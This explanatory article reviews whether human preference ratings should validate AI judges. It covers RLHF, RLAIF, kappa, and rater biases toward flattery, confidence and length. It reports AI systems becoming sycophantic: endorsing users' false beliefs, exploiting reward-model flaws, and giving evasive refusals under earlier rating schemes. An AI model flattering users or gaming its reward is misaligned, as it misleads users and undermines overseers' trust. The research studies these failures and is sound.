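# Whether human preference judgments should be the gold standard for validating AI feedback

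## How is AI feedback checked against human preferences?

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn most of what they know in pre-training, by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. A pre-trained model can continue a document but is an unreliable assistant. To improve it, developers have its answers scored, then train it further to give answers that score well. At first people did the scoring, but AI models now do much of it. Their scores, rankings and critiques are called *AI feedback*, whether developers use them to train a model or to evaluate one. The model that gives the feedback is the *AI judge*, usually a language model with a list of criteria in its prompt.

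Developers usually justify using an AI judge by showing that its verdicts agree with those of human raters. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the human verdicts are and where in the process they are used.

### RLHF, RLAIF and constitutional AI

The older procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe it in three stages. In the first, developers fine-tune the pre-trained model on example answers written by people. In the second, they collect pairs of model answers to the same prompt and ask a human rater to pick the better one, since most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In an example the survey takes from a real dataset, the prompt asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma";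 another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. A *preference judgment* like this doesn't include a reason, so we can't tell from the choice alone whether the rater preferred that answer for the correct name, the extra length or the polite caveat.

The choices then train a *reward model*, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

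$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. A score gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned model. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. During this stage, the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters.

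*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) has an AI judge choose between the two answers instead of a human, and leaves the later steps unchanged. Its main attraction is price. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, and an AI one less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise and a lot of bias. The claim that human data have little bias is open to dispute, because raters have consistent tastes of their own.

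The term RLAIF comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they used a *constitution* of 16 written principles, which they acknowledge choosing in an ad hoc way. In the first phase, a model answers a provocative prompt, criticizes its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewrites. The second phase is RLAIF. A model acting as judge sees a conversation, two candidate answers marked (A) and (B), and one randomly drawn principle, such as one asking which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers use the probabilities the judge assigns to (A) and (B) as the label, so a close call might be recorded as 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. They trained a reward model on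 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

### Three jobs for human judgment

People did not disappear from that experiment, then. They did three separate jobs in it.

Crowdworkers supplied training labels for helpfulness. To validate the judge, the researchers themselves wrote 438 pairs of answers, ranked the two answers in each pair, and counted how often a candidate judge picked the higher-ranked one. Crowdworkers also evaluated the finished models by talking to them and choosing between two models' replies at each turn, for about 18,000 comparisons.

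RLAIF uses an AI judge instead of people for labelling, but leaves open who validates that judge and who evaluates the finished model. The dispute over human preferences as a gold standard is about validating the judge. It also applies to evaluating the finished model when researchers cite that evaluation as proof that AI feedback worked, which they nearly always do.

The results of human evaluation also depend on the instructions raters receive. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers chose the more harmless reply, which probably rewarded evasive ones ("I can't answer that"). For the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer a reply that engages and explains itself when both replies are equally harmless. The RLHF model in the comparison had learned from labels from the earlier period, but raters judged it under the new instructions. The researchers suspect that this lowered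 its harmlessness scores, so some of the constitutional model's lead may come from the new instructions rather than from AI feedback.

### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest measure of an AI judge is its *agreement rate*, the share of items on which its verdict matches the human reference. If an AI judge and a human rater compare the same 100 pairs of answers and pick the same winner in 80, the agreement rate is 80%.

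Some of those matches are luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the judge achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ the rate one would expect if both parties handed out their verdicts at random but in their usual proportions. Suppose a rater and a judge each mark 100 answers as pass or fail. Each passes 90, and they give the same mark to 90 answers. By chance alone they would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$, so $\kappa = (0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.44$. The judge with 80% agreement on evenly split pairs, where chance gives 50%, has a kappa of 0.60. The lower agreement rate belongs to the better judge.

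Correcting for chance also lowers the agreement scores in *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams. Two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 yes-or-no grading decisions, for a kappa of 0.82. The AI judge matched one of them on 89.5%, for a kappa of 0.69. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about two-thirds of the items.

### RLAIF against RLHF

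Bai and colleagues did not separate the effect of AI labels from that of human ones. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran both procedures side by side at Google on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and used a large version as the judge. Because the order of the two answers can sway a judge, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

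To validate the judge they computed what they call *AI labeler alignment*:

$$z_{acc} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j P^{AI}_{i,j} = p^{H}_i\Big]$$

Each of the $D$ pairs scores 1 if the human chose the answer ($p^H$) to which the judge gave the higher probability ($P^{AI}$), and 0 if not. The average of these scores is the agreement rate, though it goes by a different name. A judge's 51 to 49 preference counts the same as near certainty, and the formula treats the human choice as correct.

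On summarization, the judge agreed with human preferences 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues, who built the dataset, estimated that its human annotators agreed with one another 73–77% of the time, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the judge does well in absolute terms. The comparison somewhat overstates the judge's performance, because Lee and colleagues computed the 78% only on pairs where the human had expressed high confidence, whereas the 73–77% is an estimate for the dataset.

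Three raters per item then evaluated the trained models. The baseline was a model with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning.

| Task | Judge's agreement with human labels (best prompt) | Reward model's accuracy on held-out human choices: human-trained / AI-trained | Verdict of human raters on the finished model: RLHF / RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 78.0% | 79.3% / 74.2% | preferred to baseline 73% / 71% |
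| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 76.0% / 67.8% | preferred to baseline 64% / 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 72.1% / 69.7% | rated harmless 76% / 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks are not statistically significant, and in direct comparison raters liked the two methods equally. On harmlessness, RLAIF clearly did better (the baseline scored 64%). This result, which made AI feedback look like a full substitute for human labels, rested entirely on human ratings. But the researchers had a language model compare candidate versions from each training run before choosing which one to show the raters.

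The middle column shows that reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately on every task than those trained on human labels, by eight points on helpful dialogue. Yet human raters judged the models trained with them to be as good or better. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect its usefulness, and that one has to run the training and show the results to people. Agreement with human labels and success with human raters gave different results here, and the researchers relied on the raters.

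The raters may have been responding partly to length rather than quality. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline (about 160 characters against 132). After a statistical correction for length, the win rate on summarization fell from 71% to 59% for RLAIF and from 73% to 61% for RLHF. The correction removed more than half of each method's margin above 50%, but left the two methods roughly equal.

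### MT-Bench and the problem of ties

The other result from 2023 that shaped the practice concerns judges for evaluation. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 two-part questions (MT-Bench), collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the pairs as well. The headline was that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. That figure leaves out ties. For the first part of each question, the fuller results are these:

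| Who is compared | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% |
| A human and the human majority | 81% | 90% |
| Two random voters | 33% | 50% |

Part of the gap between the columns is due to chance. Random voters match a third of the time when there are three possible votes (A, B or tie) and half the time when there are two. But a kappa-style correction for this turns 66% and 85% into roughly 0.49 and 0.70, so chance can't explain the whole gap.

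The rest comes from which votes remain. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the answers in swapped order, and Zheng and colleagues counted a contradiction between its two verdicts as a tie. Leaving out ties therefore throws away the close calls, including the ones on which GPT-4 disagreed with itself, and 1,343 votes shrink to 859. Working back from those counts, GPT-4 and the human picked opposite winners in about 130 cases. In about 330 others, one of them saw a winner where the other saw a tie. Most of the disagreement was over whether there was a difference worth calling at all. Which column matters depends on the use: a developer who only needs to catch clear winners can rely on the 85%, while one who wants to separate two nearly equal models needs the close calls back. (GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so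 the choice of models moves the headline too.)

GPT-4's apparent edge over the humans, 85% against 81%, comes partly from how agreement is counted. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people match, so human–human agreement is a third. A judge that votes A matches two of the three people. Any judge that follows the majority can therefore beat human–human agreement without being any better than the people. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues also report how often a human matches the human majority, which they treat as the upper bound for GPT-4. GPT-4 falls short of that bound, with 85% against 90% when ties are excluded and 66% against 81% when they are included.

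### What the term "gold standard" claims

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are several generations old, so these percentages don't show how well the judges of late 2026 perform, but researchers still check judges in much the same way. *KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark about newly coined Korean words, reports raw agreement and kappa for its judge, describes this as a convention of the field, and cites the MT-Bench work for it. Its judge matched a human expert on 81.3% of 150 sampled verdicts ($\kappa = 0.72$), with agreement of 91% on one type of answer and 72% on another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges with five experts on three scores. The kappas, between 0.77 and 0.84, lie within the range of the experts' kappas with each other, and the researchers take this as support for letting the judges score the whole benchmark.

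In measurement, a *gold standard* is a reference that people treat as correct when they test something else against it. When a laboratory tests a cheap thermometer against a calibrated one, it counts every difference as an error in the cheap one. A comparison can still be useful without a gold standard. If two ordinary thermometers differ by a degree, at least one is wrong, though we can't tell which from the difference alone. Treating human preferences as the gold standard means counting every disagreement as the AI judge's mistake, even when the judge was right.

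Researchers do treat human judgments as correct when an AI judge disagrees with them. *BLUEX v2* classes answers that the judge accepted and the humans did not as false positives, and interprets them as a sign that the judge is lenient. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gives an argument for this practice. Its nine annotators agreed almost perfectly (the mean correlation between pairs was 0.967), so variation among them is unlikely to explain much of their disagreement with the judges. This argument holds for random variation, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all nine annotators share, since they would then also agree with each other.

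The term "gold standard" also covers two different claims. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard "for assessing human preferences", which is nearly true by definition, since people's choices settle the question of what they like. Lee and colleagues use the term for something more demanding, writing that in fields such as medicine and law the gold standard should be human experts trained to assign preferences under strict policies. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the use of AI judges, points out that agreement with a chosen reference captures only one aspect of validity, and that researchers often use a judge on new tasks as if earlier studies had already validated it. In this way, a judge validated on what raters like can end up being used to determine which answers are good, without anyone having checked that the answers raters like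 are the good ones.

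## What do human raters reward besides quality?

Human raters can prefer an answer because it is correct, but also because it agrees with the user, sounds confident or is long. These effects are mostly small in any one comparison, but they matter because validating an AI judge against human preferences penalizes it for not sharing the raters' tastes, and because training can turn a slight preference into a large one.

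### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* means matching a user's views, or flattering the user, at the expense of truth or of the user's own interest. The best-known early study of its origins is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The models in it are long out of date, but its findings about human raters are still relevant. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more polite, and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. They then predicted the human choice from those features:

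$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight of that feature is $\alpha_i$. Fitting all the weights at once shows how much agreeing with the user helps an answer when both answers are equally truthful, polite and so on.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was stronger. Truthfulness helped too. No single feature moved an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points, so at most from 50% to 56%. (One weakness is that "truthful" here means truthful in GPT-4's opinion. Where GPT-4 missed an error, the regression didn't fully control for truth.)

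To get around that, Sharma and colleagues ran a second experiment with 266 misconceptions, ranging from easy (5G caused the coronavirus) to hard (the sun looks yellow from space). For each, they prepared a persuasive, sycophantic paragraph endorsing the misconception and a paragraph explaining why it is wrong. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, behaved similarly. On the hardest group, it scored the sycophantic paragraph higher 45% of the time.

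In the same experiment, the reward model preferred sycophantic paragraphs to plain corrections 95% of the time. But the plain corrections were single sentences like "I don't think that's right", while the researchers had picked each sycophantic paragraph as the best of 4,096 attempts. Effort and detail therefore probably explain much of the preference. The 45% figure is fairer, although there too only the sycophantic responses were picked from 4,096 attempts.

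The crowdworkers in this experiment were also judging answers to someone else, so they were misled by persuasive writing on subjects they didn't know well, not by flattery. To find out how people rate answers that flatter them, researchers have to ask the users who receive those answers.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where commenters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either took the poster's side or agreed with the commenters. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

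In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They trusted the sycophantic model 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologize or make amends (by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second). Participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery.

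Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. In ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, co-author Cinoo Lee says that giving the same content a more neutral tone made no difference. The effect therefore came from the verdict on the user's behaviour rather than the warm wording.

However, the comparison was between an endorsement and a rebuke, and a tactful friend would give neither. Some of the 9% may reflect dislike of being told off rather than a taste for flattery, and the design can't separate the two.

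*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. The study gave 1,500 participants AI advice across 30 decision tasks from economics and the social sciences. The model was measurably sycophantic, but participants did not prefer more sycophancy, and on average the advice moved them away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had predicted otherwise. People may want agreement mainly when their own conduct is in question, and information when they have a choice to make, which would reconcile the results. None of these studies tested this directly, but if so, the size of the bias would depend heavily on which prompts a preference dataset contains.

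### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) put their conclusion in their title, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. Their two-part study is also older work, on models that made many more mistakes than current ones.

In the first part, they collected 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most by four language models and the rest reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition, irrelevance and refusal to answer. A separate group gave each text an overall quality score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score:

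$$\text{score} \approx b - \sum_k w_k e_k$$

where $e_k$ records whether the first group marked error $k$, and $w_k$ is the number of points it costs. They fitted the weights with a *lasso* regression, which adds a penalty for every non-zero weight and so drops the predictors that contribute little.

Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusing to answer lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information from the user's request lowered them much less. The other four types were very rare in the sample, so their zero weights are weak evidence that raters ignore them.

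The low weight on factual errors could mean that the raters didn't care about false statements or that they didn't notice them, and the regression can't fully separate the two. The error marks also came from crowdworkers, who agreed with each other much less about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale) than about refusals (0.94), and noisy marks pull a regression weight towards zero. Whether the raters didn't care or didn't notice, a high preference score is weak evidence that the text is true.

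Asking raters about specific errors doesn't entirely solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included texts that answered a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although a mismatched prompt can't cause either fault. They seem to have decided that the texts were bad and then found faults to match.

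The second part tests confidence itself. The researchers generated 1,500 new texts, using hidden instructions to make the models write assertively or cautiously, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table gives the share of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals.

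| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers missed most of the errors in every row except the cautious one. They reported three times as many errors in cautious texts as in assertive ones, whereas the researchers found half as many, possibly because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. An AI judge that caught every error the researchers caught would disagree with the crowdworkers on about 22 of every 100 assertive texts, and a validation study that used the crowdworkers as its gold standard would count all 22 as the judge's mistakes.

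The study's most quoted number, a correlation of 0.68 between a text's assertiveness and its overall quality score, is weaker evidence than the table. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, since good answers may simply seem more assertive. The rating form added to the problem by asking how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, because persuasiveness is close to being a kind of quality.

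The hidden instructions deliberately changed the tone of the texts, but they also changed the content. The cautious texts got the lowest quality scores, but we can't attribute those scores to tone alone. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model in cautious mode replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and offered to explain ordinary gin. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. A rater could reasonably mark such answers down for their content.

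It is well supported that raters miss more errors in confident writing, but less certain how much confidence raises their scores when the content is the same. The assertive texts in this experiment contained more errors than the baseline, although there is a sensible argument for giving confidence some credit, because people who know a subject usually sound surer. Complex language was a better guide to accuracy. The complex texts had fewer errors than the simple ones, but the crowdworkers' error counts barely reflected the difference.

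### Length and formatting

In the comparison of RLAIF with RLHF, raters seemed to favour longer summaries. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until the texts became repetitive.

For larger numbers, researchers turn to *arenas*, public websites where people type a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes with a clear winner from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They extended the Bradley–Terry model with terms for style:

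$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $f$ (in standard deviations), and $\gamma_f$ is how much that feature helps. Because each model has its own strength term, a model that is both good and wordy doesn't automatically make wordiness look good.

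With all the features in the model, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%. For two otherwise equal answers, that turns a 50% chance of winning into 52%. Bold text raised the odds by 11% and a more varied vocabulary by 17%. The length effect was larger among shorter answers, at 45%, which turns a 50% chance into 59%.

These effects are modest in a single vote, but they change the rankings a lot. A model that always writes long, heavily formatted answers gets the bonus in every vote, and many models are close enough in strength for the bonus to change their order. After the full correction, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. One of OpenAI's open-weight models fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3, which writes more concisely, rose 43. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the site's own style correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and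 Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard introduced this sort of correction in 2024 to separate substance from style, according to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). *VisionArena* (2024) applied it to questions about images and found large changes in the rankings for captioning.

Whether the corrected ranking is better depends on whether length is a bias, since a longer answer may cover more. The larger effect of length among short answers fits this explanation, because extra words should help most where an answer might be missing something. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with seven benchmarks of ability that involve no voting. If voters were merely falling for style, the correction should have brought the ranking closer to these benchmarks, but it didn't. The correlation with the broadest of them, the Epoch Capabilities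 Index, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and 0.64 after correcting for everything. The formatting correction lowered the estimated correlation with all seven benchmarks, though none of those differences was statistically clear.

That is a problem for anyone who treats length correction as removing an error, but it doesn't show that voters were judging quality. Science and coding benchmarks don't measure everything people want from an answer, and strong models may tend to format more, which would make style a rough proxy for ability.

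Some voters seem to take shortcuts. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French arena's data, warns that users may vote without reading both answers carefully. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the bonus for bold text was 16% when people voted after one question but only 3% when they had continued the conversation, whereas the bonuses for length and vocabulary changed little. Bold text is visible at a glance, so we would expect this pattern if it sways quick votes. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ in other ways. As Zilinskas and colleagues conclude, settling the matter requires an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content.

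How researchers ask the question may also matter. In *SocialArena* (2026), raters compared role-playing answers using detailed criteria and had to justify each choice. The longer answer won only 51% of the time. That's encouraging, but the answers were short and the median difference in length between winner and loser was three tokens (word fragments), so length had little chance to influence the raters.

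### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* why training can make a model's preference for agreement much stronger than its raters' preference. A six-point preference among raters might be tolerable if the model copied it at its original strength.

Take a prompt $x$ in which the user states a false belief, and let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. In RLHF, the ideal trade-off between a high score and the penalty for straying from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, is a reweighted version of that model:

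$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ is the optimization pressure. It is the inverse of the penalty's weight, so a weaker penalty means a larger $\beta$. The change in how often the model endorses the false belief is then exactly

$$P_{\pi_\beta}(A=1) - P_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(A=1) = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

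Training makes endorsement of the false belief more common if the starting model's endorsing answers tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$ than its correcting ones, and rarer if they tend to have lower values. When $\beta$ is small, the direction of the change depends on whether endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

To see the size of the effect, suppose the starting model endorses the false belief in 20% of its answers. Raters who see one endorsing answer and one correcting answer pick the endorsing one 55% of the time, which is almost a coin flip. In the Bradley–Terry model, that means a score gap of 0.2. For simplicity, let every endorsing answer score 0.2 and every correcting answer 0. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^{0.2\beta}$:

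| Optimization pressure $\beta$ | Share of answers endorsing the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters only slightly favored agreement, yet at $\beta = 10$ the model endorses the false belief in about two answers out of three. The result also depends on how often the untrained model endorsed the belief. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same pressure would raise that to about 7%, because training has little to amplify in a model that reliably gets the facts right.

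The same thing can happen without further training. In *best-of-N* sampling, a developer draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, the developer keeps an endorsing answer whenever at least one is drawn, so with ten draws the rate is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the score gap back to the raters. For every pairing of an endorsing answer with a correcting one, they convert the raters' preference into log-odds, then average the results. If the average is positive and the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward model will favour endorsement on average. Winning a majority of votes doesn't guarantee a positive average, because a few pairings in which raters strongly reject endorsement can outweigh a mild preference for it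 elsewhere. Suppose endorsement wins 55% of votes in nine pairings out of ten but loses 99 to 1 in the tenth, where the flattery is blatant. The log-odds are about +0.2 nine times and −4.6 once, so the average is negative, and training under weak optimization pressure reduces endorsement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters lean towards agreement because they prefer answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as in an arena, than when a stranger judges them. They haven't tested this conjecture, but it fits the difference between Sharma's crowdworkers, who mostly picked the correction, and Cheng's participants, who were rating advice about themselves.

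The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, so Shapira and colleagues checked its main prediction on real reward models. They added a user's wrong suggestion or unfounded challenge to factual questions, then generated 64 answers to each prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Increasing $N$ in best-of-$N$ sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

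If raters' preference for or against flattery varies from prompt to prompt, that helps to explain why Sharma and colleagues, in the older study, found that optimizing against Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but reduced others. They also found that the model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference data can't be the only cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed five families of models through training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from the pre-trained models but present in every version that had gone through later training. That later training includes fine-tuning on example answers as well as preference optimization, so preference optimization may not be solely responsible.

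As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's endorsing and correcting answers. In the example, $\lambda$ comes out at 0.2, which cancels the gap exactly and brings endorsement back to 20%. It doesn't go lower, because the penalty is designed only to stop training from making things worse. They prove that, of all the ways to guarantee this, theirs changes the result of ordinary RLHF the least. They haven't trained a model with it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

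This is difficult in practice because someone has to identify which answers endorse the user's belief and which beliefs are false. The raters' votes can't be used to determine which beliefs are false, since the votes are what needs correcting. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on AI oversight, which might avoid inheriting the raters' bias. An AI judge could avoid it only if it hadn't already learned the bias from human preferences, and Claude 2's reward model apparently had.

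## Can lay raters judge content that needs expertise?

Raters who have never studied pharmacology can't tell whether two drugs interact, however fair-minded they are. This problem differs from a bias such as enjoying flattery, because a biased rater may still know which of two answers is correct. Developers can reduce a bias by telling raters to ignore tone, or by estimating the effect of length and subtracting it, but neither method gives raters the knowledge they lack.

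Raters who can't check a claim still have to choose, so they rely on visible cues such as confident wording. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible, and they sometimes rewarded the fluency and apparent completeness that made them miss errors. These cues have some value in judging human writing, but a language model can write fluently at any length about things it gets wrong.

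### The limits of majority voting

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority verdict. Suppose an odd number $n$ of raters vote independently, and each has a probability $p$ of being right. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three raters are each right 45% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 42.5% of the time. The majority is right when all three raters are, or when exactly two are, which can happen in three ways, so the probability is $0.45^3 + 3 \times 0.45^2 \times 0.55 \approx 0.425$. This is slightly worse than a single rater, and adding more raters lowers the accuracy further.

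| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |

Majority voting can lower accuracy even when raters are right more than half the time overall. Suppose they are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where the wrong answer sounds better. Their average is 60%, so a developer would expect voting to help. But a majority of eleven raters gets almost all the easy questions right and only 8% of the hard ones, for a total of 54%. Voting removes mistakes that only a few raters make, but on the hard questions most raters make the same mistake.

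The result also depends on which annotators are included. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction, so their errors didn't cancel out.

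A more careful method is to weight the votes. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each rater reports one verdict when another is correct. On a set of news summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers, the method found different error patterns in the two groups without being given the raters' group membership. However, it has no correct answers to learn from, and it starts from the assumption that raters are more likely to report the correct verdict than any particular wrong one. If most of the raters lack the same knowledge, the method would probably treat an expert who disagrees with them as unreliable.

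Zhang and colleagues also prove that a form offering only "A" or "B" hides how many raters saw no real difference. A 60–40 split may mean that every rater had a preference or that most were guessing. Letting raters declare a tie reveals some of the guessing.

### Emotional support

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared lay raters, trained raters and AI judges on the same answers. The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one under three personas: the default (no special instruction), a close friend of the poster, and the poster's therapist.

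Raters scored three behaviours. *Soothe* means comforting the poster, for example by telling them that their feelings make sense. *Reframe* means offering another way to see the situation, or gently questioning the poster's view of who is at fault. *Endorse* means agreeing with the poster's account of other people's motives or blame, as in "They clearly don't respect you", when the model knows those people only from the post. Each behaviour has three components, and raters marked whether each component was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4.

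Two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored nearly 9,000 answers this way. Both the friend and the therapist soothed more than the default, by 0.35 and 0.48 standard deviations. The friend also endorsed more (+0.21) and reframed less (−0.08), while the therapist endorsed less (−0.10) and reframed more (+0.22). So two answers can both sound warm while one supports the poster's grievance and the other questions it.

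To check the judges, two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the answers without seeing the personas or the AI scores. The lay raters were 94 American adults, who each read one post and its three answers. About three of them rated each answer on a simplified version of the same form. The kappas below give partial credit for near misses.

| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
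|---|---|---|---|
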